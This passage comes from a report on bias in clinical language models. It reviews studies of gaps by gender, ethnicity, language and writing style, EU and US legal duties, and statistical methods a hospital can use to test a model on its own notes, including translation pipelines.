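Zhang and colleagues also used the notes-trained model for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital or had a particular disease. Recall differed reliably between men and women in 13 tasks and was higher for men in 8 of them. For Hispanic patients it differed in 7 tasks and was lower in all 7.

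The abstract lists patients' language among the attributes on which the model often favoured the majority, but 5 of the 7 recall gaps favoured patients who did not speak English. In 8 of the 9 tasks with a reliable difference, the model was also worse at ruling out conditions that these patients did not have, so it leaned towards predicting illness in them. Because the notes were in English, these differences reflect how clinicians wrote about these patients, or how sick they were, and not the language of the text.

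With 57 tasks, about three gaps would look statistically significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this and still found many gaps by ethnicity and insurance. They took the correct answers from billing codes, which can also be wrong or biased.

The associations were difficult to remove. The researchers trained the model against a second network that tried to guess the patient's gender from the model's representations. The number of tasks with a recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in ruling out conditions stayed at 20. After this training, a new classifier could still extract the patient's gender from the representations.

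*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) later compared a clinical BERT with BioWordVec, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed representation. Both models linked gender to mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits, though BioWordVec did so more strongly, and some of the links contradicted the medical literature. All the models in these two studies are long out of date.

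### Judgemental wording in notes

Clinicians describe some patients more harshly than others, and a model trained on their notes can reproduce this bias. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) cite research linking the tone of notes to clinicians' bias against minority groups, and a 2018 experiment with written case descriptions as evidence that such bias can worsen care. Their study tests whether models can identify biased language, which a hospital might want to do, for example, to keep it out of training text.

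The researchers collected 55 words that can carry a judgement, such as "noncompliant", "difficult" and "pleasant". They extracted 1,015 short passages containing these words from delivery notes at Mount Sinai in New York, and 275 from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Three clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. Labels depended on context, so "difficult" was neutral in "a difficult extraction" during a birth but stigmatising in "a difficult historian", meaning a patient who gives an unclear account. The clinicians labelled 19% of the New York passages and 27% of the Boston ones as stigmatising.

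The team trained or prompted every model in the table with New York passages, except in the zero-shot test. Each model received the passage and the word to judge. Scores are F1.

| Model | Method | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Med42 70B | Improved instructions and examples | 0.87 | 0.62 |
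| Llama 3.3 70B | Improved instructions and examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Zero-shot | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting on the New York notes, but no model did well on the Boston ones. Landi and colleagues report a 44% drop in GatorTron's score, but the drop calculated from their scores is 31%. They may have divided the difference by the lower score instead of the higher one.

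They conclude that differences between medical specialties matter more than differences between hospitals, but the experiment can't separate the two because the Boston passages came from both a different hospital and different specialties. The models were also tested on 13 words absent from their fine-tuning data, since all 55 words appeared in the Boston passages but only 42 appeared in the New York notes. Different labelling habits are a less likely cause here than in the Pakistani study, because the same three clinicians labelled both sets.

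When GatorTron was trained on Boston notes and tested on New York notes, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The drop was smaller than in the other direction, but the final score was close to the 0.66 from that test. A hospital that used such a tool to clean another hospital's notes would probably miss much of the judgemental wording and delete some harmless text. The study did not compare patient groups, so it cannot show whether the tool would protect some patients better than others. It tested no generative models from 2026.

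### Names left in shared notes

De-identification software removes names and other identifying details before hospitals share notes for research or model training. It can miss some patients' names more often than others'.

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools that remove names from health notes. The researchers marked where names appeared in 100 real discharge records from a Boston hospital group, then filled those places with names that differed by gender, race and popularity, producing 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. The racial gap in the table is the average absolute difference, in points, between recall for each of four groups of names (white, black, Asian and Hispanic) and recall for all four combined.

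| Tool | Names found | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| flair (open source) | 97.4% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 2.3 |
| NeuroNER (open source) | 94.4% | 4.5 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 2.2 |
| Google | 86.9% | 2.5 |
| spaCy (open source) | 62.9% | 1.3 |

The three commercial services found white and Hispanic names more reliably than black and Asian ones. Across the nine tools, recall was higher for very rare white names than for more common Asian names. The two hardest names to find were An Dizon and An Son, because "An" is also an English word. But double meanings do not explain the whole gap, since most tools ranked the racial groups in much the same order when every first name had a second meaning.

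Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the tools on clinical notes filled with varied names. NeuroNER's recall rose from 95.3% to 97.8%, and its racial gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. They report a significant reduction in bias for both tools, but spaCy's racial gap narrowed only from 2.7 to 2.4 points, even though its recall rose from 62.3% to 95.0%. Fine-tuning on popular names alone lowered NeuroNER's recall to 86.5% and widened its gap between common and rare names from 3.0 to 11.8 points.

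Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to addresses, phone numbers and other details in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They took English discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and replaced the American details with invented ones typical of speakers of five other languages. The table shows the share of the details that each model found.

| Model | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
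|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on American details | 99% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned on American details | 99% | 87% | 84% | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on all the varieties | | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on all but the one tested | | 99.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

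Of every 1,000 identifying details in each group, the first BERT model would leave about 10 American ones and 250 Bengali ones in the notes. Llama's miss rates were much more even, but a quarter of the text it removed from American notes was not identifying, and it processed about 10 words a second compared with BERT's 2,000. Fine-tuning BERT on varied details nearly closed the gap, even for a variety left out of its training. The true improvement may be smaller, because the program that generated the details has only a short list of names for some languages, so the test notes may have repeated names from training.

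De-identification models can also put patients at risk by removing too much text. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), by some of the same researchers, physicians reviewed text that these models had wrongly deleted. For one model, they judged 22 of 500 sampled deletions to be clinically relevant, 15 of them serious errors. The paper reports that 70 to 80% of all wrong deletions were serious, but these counts suggest that the figure applies only to the few clinically relevant ones.

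Poor de-identification may also prolong the shortage of training text that caused the errors. A hospital that can't remove names reliably will be reluctant to share its notes, so its language and writing style will stay rare in the next model's pretraining data. This is a reasonable inference, but the two studies tested only English notes and did not examine what hospitals decide to share.

### Does a lower score mean worse care?

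Evidence from systems in everyday use is scarce. Xiao and colleagues tested services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were selling at the time, but they used inserted names and did not look for real leaks. Zhang, Landi and their colleagues tested models on real notes, but no hospital was using those models for care. The finding that models gave women wrong advice more often than men also came from an experiment. Each step from training text to patient is plausible, and several have experimental support, but none of these studies followed an error through to a patient.

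Zhang and colleagues doubted that every gap they measured would lead to a difference in treatment. Their doubt is reasonable, because a clinician may check the model's output before acting on it. Without the model, the second hospital might also have no tool, in which case the model's 650 correct entries are a gain.

Checking helps less than it seems to, because clinicians usually check only what the model has found. Suppose nurses at both hospitals check every patient on the registry list against the notes and delete the 150 wrong entries from each list. The lists shrink to 850 and 650, so the second hospital's apparent shortfall grows from 20% to 24%, and the same 350 patients are still missing. To find them, the nurses would have to read the notes of patients the model did not list, which is the work the hospital bought the model to avoid.

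Whether the model is an improvement depends on what the hospital did before. If staff used to read every chart and found 80% of reactions at both hospitals, replacing them with the model would catch reactions in 50 more patients at the first hospital and miss them in 150 more at the second. An empty allergy list can be worse than no list, because a doctor may assume that someone asked the patient and the patient reported no allergies.

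If nobody read the charts before, the model helps both hospitals but helps the second one less. Refusing to use it at the second hospital would widen the gap, so the case for using it is strong. But this doesn't justify comparing the hospitals by the model's raw counts, or assuming that a patient it didn't list had no reactions.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including emergency triage systems and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Their makers must use training and test data that represent the intended patients and suit the place of use. They must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and design the systems to allow human oversight. A company that sold a triage model trained on Florida notes to a hospital in Kraków would therefore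 have to consider whether its data suited Polish patients. A registry that only counts cases would probably not be high-risk.

The original timetable applied these duties to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices. Under either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. A hospital buying a triage system needs to check whether the postponement covers it.

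### Legal duties in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, covers race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Language is not on the list, although US regulators have long treated some language barriers as discrimination based on national origin.

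According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the rule also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the listed characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In a letter, the civil rights office at HHS explains that the rule does not require a particular method for identifying that risk.

These two duties may not apply to a model that processes notes, because free text has no field that measures national origin, even if a note mentions an interpreter. DLA Piper also notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model if it supports clinical decisions. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule's definition of these tools includes those that assess a patient's health or recommend care but excludes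 automated medical coding. A model that turns notes into billing codes would therefore fall outside the rule, even if a registry later counted those codes.

In October 2025, a Mississippi court cancelled parts of the 2024 regulation to the extent that they covered gender identity, but the rule on decision support tools remains in force. A Federal Register (2026) notice published in June does not list that rule among the cancelled provisions, and it confirms that the rest of the regulation still applies.

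Another change may matter more for language bias. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the end of "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, as would normally be the case when a hospital's model misses more in some patients' notes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary for care providers, explains that individuals already could not sue over such effects under Title VI, so the change leaves them with effectively no remedy under that law. The change applies only to Title VI and does not repeal the rule on decision support tools, but HHS is now less certain to pursue an unintended gap of this kind.

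Hospitals may also lose a source of information about the models they buy. A 2023 federal rule required vendors of health record software to supply a "model card" for their AI tools, describing the training data and how they maintain the tool. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC, the federal health IT office, had proposed dropping this requirement because it had no public evidence that the cards had improved care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule from October, has a section on decision support, so hospitals should check it before relying on a card. Without a card, a hospital in Texas might not find out that a vendor had trained its model almost entirely on notes from Boston.

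## How to measure language and style bias on local notes

The Texas hospital could still find out how well the model handles its notes by testing it on a sample. This needs a few hundred notes, two clinicians and some fairly simple statistics. The team should decide how to score the model before running the test, because people who have seen the results tend to favour whichever measure makes the model look acceptable.

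### Choosing the notes

The first step is to choose a sample of notes. A simple random sample often contains too few of the notes most likely to cause errors. If one note in ten mixes Hindi and English, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 30 mixed notes. It is better to group the hospital's notes by author, department and patient group and draw a set number from each group, which might give 150 English notes and 150 mixed ones.

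The team then needs to weight the overall score by each group's share of the hospital's notes. If the model handles 90% of the English notes correctly and 70% of the mixed ones, the plain average is 80%. But if 90% of the hospital's notes are in English and 10% are mixed, the weighted average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. The team should also report the two scores separately so that readers can see the 20-point gap.

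The sample should include notes in which the model found nothing, which the nurses' check of the registry list left out. The team should also limit the number of notes from any one author, or one doctor's habits could be mistaken for the style of a whole department. Someone needs to read each note to record its language, because the field for a patient's preferred language shows what the patient speaks, and the doctor may have written in another language.

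### Labelling rules and agreement

Clinicians then label the correct answers, following written rules. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) describes a good procedure for labelling 14 problems, such as falls and delirium, in the records of older Scottish patients. Its rules settle many doubtful cases in advance. For example, "She slipped but did not fall" counts as a fall with a "negation" label. Other labels mark past events, suspected ones, and mentions that don't apply to the patient, such as a risk of falling.

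A junior doctor and a geriatrician labelled the same 50 summaries, met to discuss their disagreements, and added examples to the rules. They then both labelled 409 more summaries for the test set. Their agreement on phrases and all their extra labels, measured by F1, rose from 0.53 to 0.70. The meeting probably helped, though the second set may have been easier. Agreement on whether a summary mentioned each problem at all was already 0.93 in the first round, so a hospital that needs only that information can avoid much of the discussion about exact phrases.

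Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Suppose two clinicians each check the same 100 notes for a drug reaction. Both find a reaction in 4 of the notes, each finds one in 3 notes where the other does not, and neither finds one in the remaining 90. They agree on 94% of the notes, but mostly on notes where neither finds a reaction. Each finds a reaction in 7% of the notes, so they would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 87% by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, or (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54.

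*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* warns about the same problem with rare findings and suggests measuring agreement on the positive cases. Here, that agreement is 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 3 + 3) = 0.57, which is the F1 score with one clinician's answers as the reference. F1 also works for marked phrases, where kappa does not, because nobody can count the phrases that both clinicians left unmarked. *A clinical trials corpus annotated with UMLS entities* used F1 for this reason. Its annotators double-labelled about 10% of the texts, choosing two-thirds of them at random and the rest for difficulty. A hospital that samples texts this way should report agreement separately for the two groups, since the difficult texts would lower the overall figure.

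The two clinicians should work independently and without seeing the output of the model under test. *Morpheus* (2026) tested software that removes identifying details from Greek notes. Two doctors separately corrected machine-suggested labels on 500 artificial notes, and a consultant settled their disagreements. Starting from suggestions saves time, but both doctors may overlook the same mistake, which inflates their measured agreement.

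Human annotators can agree with each other less in one language than in another, which affects how to interpret a gap between a model's scores in those languages. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on real pathology and radiology reports from three countries. For reports on soft-tissue tumours, the best model scored 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch, while agreement between the human annotators was 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Dutch. The Dutch reports were evidently harder to label, so the model's six-point gap is weak evidence that it struggled with Dutch. The models' slight lead over the humans also means little, because the models were scored against labels that the annotators had already agreed on.

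### Setting the metric and the acceptable gap

The right metric depends on what the hospital will do with the output. For an allergy list, recall matters most, because a missed allergy is more dangerous than a false one. The team sets the largest gap in recall it will accept between groups of notes. If it allows recall to be 5 points lower in mixed-language notes than in English ones, it accepts missing 50 more patients for every 1,000 with a reaction. The team also needs a minimum score for each group, since a model that misses half the allergies in both groups has no gap.

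The team should write down these limits, along with the model version, the prompt, the rules for matching answers and the main comparison it plans to make. If it makes ten comparisons between groups of notes and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a gap, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one gap even if none exists (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the comparisons are independent). Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the first to be below 0.05/10, the second below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

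Chandrahas (2026) built this correction into *evalci*, a free statistics library, and applied it to the published scores of nine models on a general knowledge test. Although the test had 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking could have been due to chance.

### Separating language, style and case mix

A gap in accuracy between two groups of notes may come from case mix, meaning the kinds of patients and illnesses in each group, rather than from language. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clinic notes and 60% of intensive care notes, whatever their language. If 80% of the English notes and 40% of the local-language notes come from clinics, and the rest come from intensive care, the model scores 84% in English and 72% in the local language, a 12-point gap due entirely to case mix.

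Comparing notes within each department removes this problem, but the patients may still differ in other ways. Paired designs hold more constant by using several versions of the same case or note.

| Design | What stays the same | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes, compared by group | Nothing by default | Patients, authors, departments, difficulty of labelling |
| The same case in two languages | The patient and the clinical facts | Translation errors, and any shorthand lost in translation |
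| The same case by several writers | The patient and the language | Which facts each writer includes, habits they all share, and the extra care people take in a study |
| The same note with altered form | The patient, the author and the facts, if someone checks them | Whether anyone writes that way, and the effect of any habit the team did not alter |

Writing half the cases first in English and half first in the local language, then translating each into the other, shows how much of a gap comes from translation. Translation probably lowered GPT-4o's English score on the Chinese licensing exam. Suppose English leads by 6 points on cases first written in English and by 0 points on cases first written in the local language. The average, 3 points, estimates the advantage of English. The original version also has an estimated 3-point advantage over its translation, which adds to the English lead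 in the first set and cancels it in the second. This assumes that translation lowers scores by the same amount in both directions.

If several doctors write the notes, as in the Japanese study of ten physicians, the team can compare scores between doctors. But if each doctor writes in only one language, a difference in scores between languages could be due to the doctors instead. Bilingual doctors, as in the Montreal example, avoid this problem if they write both versions, with some writing the English one first and others the local-language one first.

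Altering real notes can identify which writing habit causes the errors. If a model misses the paused drug in "Cr 1.9, metformin held" but finds it after a clinician changes "Cr" to "creatinine", the abbreviation was probably the problem. As in the tests on patient messages, the team should also rerun the unaltered notes to see how often the output changes by chance.

Combining designs reveals whether language and style make each other worse. Suppose clinicians prepare the same cases in four versions, and the model scores as follows:

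| | Full sentences | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 84 |
| Local language | 87 | 70 |

The local language alone lowers the score by 3 points and shorthand alone lowers it by 6, but the two together lower it by 20, more than the 9 points one would expect from adding them. A test on translated cases in full sentences would have shown only the 3-point gap.

### A paired test on 200 cases

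Suppose bilingual clinicians prepare 200 cases in English and in the local language, and the model answers each case in both.

| | Right in the local language | Wrong in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 130 | 30 |
| Wrong in English | 12 | 28 |

The model is right in 160 cases in English (80%) and 142 in the local language (71%), a gap of 9 points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 42 cases in which the two answers differ in correctness. If language made no difference, about 21 of them would fall each way. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

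(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

Under a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, this figure gives a p-value of about 0.005. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 times in 1,000. Chandrahas's library makes a small correction that lowers the figure to 6.9 and raises the p-value to about 0.009. With fewer than 25 differing cases, the library calculates the probability exactly, because the chi-square approximation becomes unreliable.

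A confidence interval shows how large the gap could plausibly be, which the p-value doesn't. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of cases to another, is √(42 − 18²/200) / 200, or 3.2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 9 ± 6.2 points, or roughly 3 to 15. Treating the English and local-language cases as if they concerned different patients would widen the interval to between 1 and 17. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, just as a hard case tends to be hard in both languages.

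If the hospital had set its acceptable gap at 5 points, the team could conclude from this test that a gap exists, but not whether it exceeds that limit. Showing that the gap is below 5 points would take more cases. Even if the model were equally good in both languages, and its paired answers differed in correctness as often as they did here, the team would need about 660 paired cases for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 5 points.

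Small tests can easily miss a real gap. If a model gets 6 of 40 cases right only in English and 2 right only in the local language, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.29. A team would be wrong to conclude from this "no significant difference" result that the model treats the two languages equally.

### How precise a score from 60 notes is

If a model is right on 80% of 60 notes, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.052, and the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 90%. If the 60 notes come equally from three departments, the interval for each department is about 17 points either way. Narrowing the overall interval to 5 points either way takes about 246 notes, because halving an interval requires four times as many.

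The usual 95% interval is unreliable for small samples and extreme scores. A model that is right on all 60 notes would get an interval of 100% plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which shifts the estimate slightly towards 50%. The Wilson interval for 48 correct notes out of 60 is 68% to 88%, and for 60 out of 60 it is 94% to 100%.

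### Why tokens are not independent

Extraction tests can make a small sample look large, because tokens from one note share an author, a patient and a layout. If a doctor writes "SOB" ten times in a note and the model misreads it each time, that is closer to one error than to ten. If 60 notes contain 200 tokens each and a model labels 80% of the 12,000 tokens correctly, treating the tokens as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of only 0.7 points either way, which is too narrow.

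The effect depends on how strongly errors within a note are correlated. With m tokens per note and a correlation of r between their errors, the true variance is about 1 + (m − 1) × r times the simple estimate. For 200 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 20.9. The interval widens by its square root, about 4.6, from 0.7 points to 3.3.

Miller found a similar effect in real tests. Allowing for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test that repeated 250 questions in ten languages. A hospital that tests 100 cases in four languages therefore has 100 independent cases, not 400.

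One solution is to resample whole notes. The team draws 60 notes at random from its 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the F1 score. It does this about 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. If a few doctors wrote most of the notes, it should resample doctors instead. Guellil and colleagues' 2,040 summaries came from only 200 patients, so resampling patients would be safer. The intervals can still be too narrow when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling understated the uncertainty in small tests, including tests of F1 scores.

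### Exact matching and output limits

Strict phrase matching can lower scores more for some writing styles than for others. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested an encoder on finding medical decisions in real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Under exact matching, it found 58% of the tersest passages but only 24% of those where words such as "the" and "if" were most common, which often contained advice to patients. When they also accepted answers that overlapped the reference by at least half, the gap shrank from 34 points to 12. About two-thirds of the original gap therefore came from disagreement over where a passage begins and ends, rather than from difficulty with narrative prose.

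Lenient rules also differ. ClinicalBERT's "mildly dilated" would still fail Elgaar and Amiri's rule because it covers only two of the five words in "a mildly dilated ascending aorta". It would pass the rule used in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026), which accepts any answer with the correct label that contains the reference or is part of it.

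One study compared encoders and generative models on Japanese case reports with 113 types of label. Exact matching lowered scores most for generative models that had not been fine-tuned. The best of these when given no examples, MedGemma 27B, scored 0.34 under the lenient rule and 0.22 under the exact one, a loss of about a third. Two fine-tuned BERT models lost only 5% and 9%. The best fine-tuned generative model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 4%, going from 0.91 to 0.88. Exact matching therefore seems to penalise models that have not learned the annotators' habits, and generative models are often tested before they have learned them. A hospital should report both exact and lenient scores for each group of notes.

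Because generative models write out every item they find, a limit on answer length can also create a gap. Raising the limit from 900 tokens to 2,600 or 4,096 improved the fine-tuned models' F1 by 0.05 to 0.09. All eight of the larger generative models beat both BERT models with the higher limit, but with the lower one the weakest of the eight scored at most 0.83, below both. As with the 70-token cap on Arabic explanations, the same limit can be more restrictive in some languages than in others, so the team should check how many answers reach it in each language.

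### A model as judge

Free-text answers take a long time to grade, so researchers often have another model grade them, which can create or hide a gap between languages. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, published in June 2026, Souza, Melo and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on 2,892 Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. The reports came from medical journals, not from hospital records. The models named the right diagnosis 7.5 to 12.1 points more often in English.

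Three other models graded the treatment plans. The judge from the Qwen family gave higher scores to the Portuguese plans, but Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b did not confirm this. When Souza and colleagues combined the three judges' scores, accuracy in the two languages differed by at most half a point. They concluded that the Portuguese advantage came from the Qwen judge.

The results table still shows the advantage, at 1.3 to 2.7 points, with intervals that exclude zero. But the table probably contains only Qwen's scores, because it lists overall scores for o3-mini of 0.84 in Portuguese and 0.82 in English, which are too high to be averages over the three judges. Those averages were 0.77 for accuracy and 0.67 for completeness, so even perfect marks for clarity would give an overall score of 0.81.

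The diagnosis gap depends on the judgments of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, which marked each answer right or wrong. The gap may be real, since it appeared for all four models, but the treatment result is a good reason to check it. If the judge failed to recognise some Portuguese disease names, the true gap is smaller.

Judges also tend to give higher scores in languages with less training text. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same general, non-clinical answers in 23 languages. Scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. GPT-4.1 mini, a newer judge, showed the same pattern.

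A judge that scores one language more generously than another could completely hide a gap in quality. Suppose a model's summaries deserve 4.2 in English and 3.8 in Hindi. If the judge adds half a point in Hindi, the Hindi summaries get 4.3 and seem slightly better than the English ones. The usual check on judges doesn't detect this, because it only tests whether they prefer the better of two answers in the same language. One judge did so 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

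A separate pass mark for each language would help, but the software then has to identify the language. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a standard tool labelled 44% of mixed English-Hindi prompts as English. Hospitals with mixed notes should have bilingual clinicians grade some answers in every language and compare their marks with the judge's.

### When a model flags too many notes

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, August 2026) tested how well 15 models detect medical errors in benchmark notes. Each note with an error, such as the wrong bacterium given as the cause of an infection, had a nearly identical partner without it. The table shows the share of notes that some of the models flagged as containing an error.

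| | English, set 1 | English, set 2 | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that contain an error | 52% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50% | 60% | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 92% | 77% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 78% | 41% | 57% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 36% | 59% | 20% | 33% |

Zhang and Beheshti describe the models' bias as dependent on language. Qwen 3 8B flagged about twice as many notes in Japanese as in Chinese. But each language had its own test set, and Gemma's rates on the two English sets differ by 25 points, so some of the variation comes from the notes. The Japanese set also contains more errors. Translating the same pairs into each language would isolate the effect of language.

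A model can get a high F1 score by flagging every note. It would catch every error, and on a set where half the notes contain one, half its flags would be correct, giving an F1 of 0.67. On the Japanese set, where 190 of 295 notes contain an error, the same model would score 0.78. A hospital could mistake this difference for better performance in Japanese, although the model did not distinguish notes with errors from notes without them in either set.

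Zhang and Beheshti therefore counted how often a model got both notes in a pair right. Random guessing would score 25% on a balanced set. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3 32B, averaged 28%. GPT-5 mini, tested only on the first English set, scored 42%. All these models are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. On the second English set, Llama 3.1 70B got both notes right in 9% to 45% of pairs, depending on the prompt wording and the method of generating answers.

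A hospital can build similar pairs from its own notes. A clinician copies each note and changes one fact in the copy, for example from "metformin held" to "metformin continued" for a patient with failing kidneys. The team then reports, for each language, how often the model flags the altered note and clears the original.

### Test notes the model has already seen

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training. Souza and colleagues checked for this by comparing diagnosis accuracy across reports published in each year from 2015 to 2024, and found that accuracy was about the same throughout. That is reassuring only if some of the reports appeared after the models' training ended, but they say the training text covered all those years, so the models could have seen reports from any of them.

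Prior exposure could also create a gap between languages. Some of the Brazilian journals publish in English, so a model may have learned a case from the original English report and recognised it more easily in the English version of the test. Souza and colleagues did not test for this, but they could by comparing the gap for reports first published in English with the gap for those first published in Portuguese.

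A hospital's private notes are safer for testing, as long as the model wasn't trained on them. If the hospital fine-tunes a model, it should divide its notes by patient, so that no patient has notes in both the training and test sets. Guellil and colleagues drew their test summaries at random from a collection with about ten per patient, so most patients in the test set probably also had summaries in the training set. A model could then score well by recognising sentences copied from one of a patient's summaries to another.

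## Translating notes into English first

If a model works better in English, a hospital can translate its notes and give the model the English version. The full pipeline has four steps: software removes names and other identifying details, a translation model turns the note into English, an English model does the task, and a program carries the results back to the original note. Here is what happens to an invented French note:

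| Step | Result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | Mme Dubois, 68 ans. ATCD : HTA, DT2. Créat 168. Metformine suspendue. | |
| Remove identifiers | NOM, 68 ans. ATCD : HTA, DT2. Créat 168. Metformine suspendue. | The name stays in, or "Mme" (Mrs) goes with it and nothing shows that the patient is a woman |
| Translate | NAME, 68 years old. History: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes. Creatinine 168. Metformin paused. | The translator drops a detail, adds one or misreads an abbreviation |
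| Run the English model | Metformin: paused | The model assumes American units, in which a creatinine of 168 is impossible |
| Map back | "Metformine suspendue", characters 49 to 68 | The program marks the wrong words |

### Removing identifiers

A hospital needs to de-identify notes before translation only if they leave its own computers, for example to reach a commercial translation service. General language models can be bad at de-identification. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on real French records from Lausanne University Hospital. Five of the six had an F1 of zero for names, while an encoder that the hospital had fine-tuned on its own documents scored 0.95.

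The paper's overall scores are 0.34 for the best small models and 0.94 for the encoder, but these scores seem to be different kinds of average. A plain average over the seven listed types of detail gives about 0.39 and 0.90, which is still a very large gap.

### What translation changes

Xu and colleagues also had the six models translate 20 discharge letters into English, and clinicians checked the translations for content that was not in the French. They found added content in none of Mistral Small's letters and in 11 of the 20 from Meditron3-Phi4, a medical model that also cut its output off at 1,000 tokens. Finding no additions in 20 letters is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, by the Wilson interval. An automatic score based on the similarity of the two texts' numerical representations ranked Phi4 first, but the clinicians preferred three models that it had ranked lower.

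Translation can also lose the meaning of local terms. Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, used Llama 3.1 70B to extract findings from 947 real Dutch reports, both in the original Dutch and after the same model had translated them into English. Accuracy was similar for most findings, but it fell from 66% to 37% for *splinterinfarcten*, a local word for small, streak-like strokes, usually in the cerebellum. The model had often translated the word as "small infarct". When the researchers instructed it to write "splinter infarct", accuracy returned to 65%. One of the researchers rated 94% of Llama's translations as good, compared with 26% of those from OPUS-MT, a dedicated translation program.

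Translating notes into English can lose medical information carried by grammar. Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, used summaries for 1,679 children at a Polish hospital. Translation turned both *pacjent* (male patient) and *pacjentka* (female patient) into "patient", and Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the child's sex fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The doctors wrote ages in the form "5 4/12", meaning five years and four months. On one doctor's summaries, Llama's average error in age rose from 0.2 to 3.4 years after translation.

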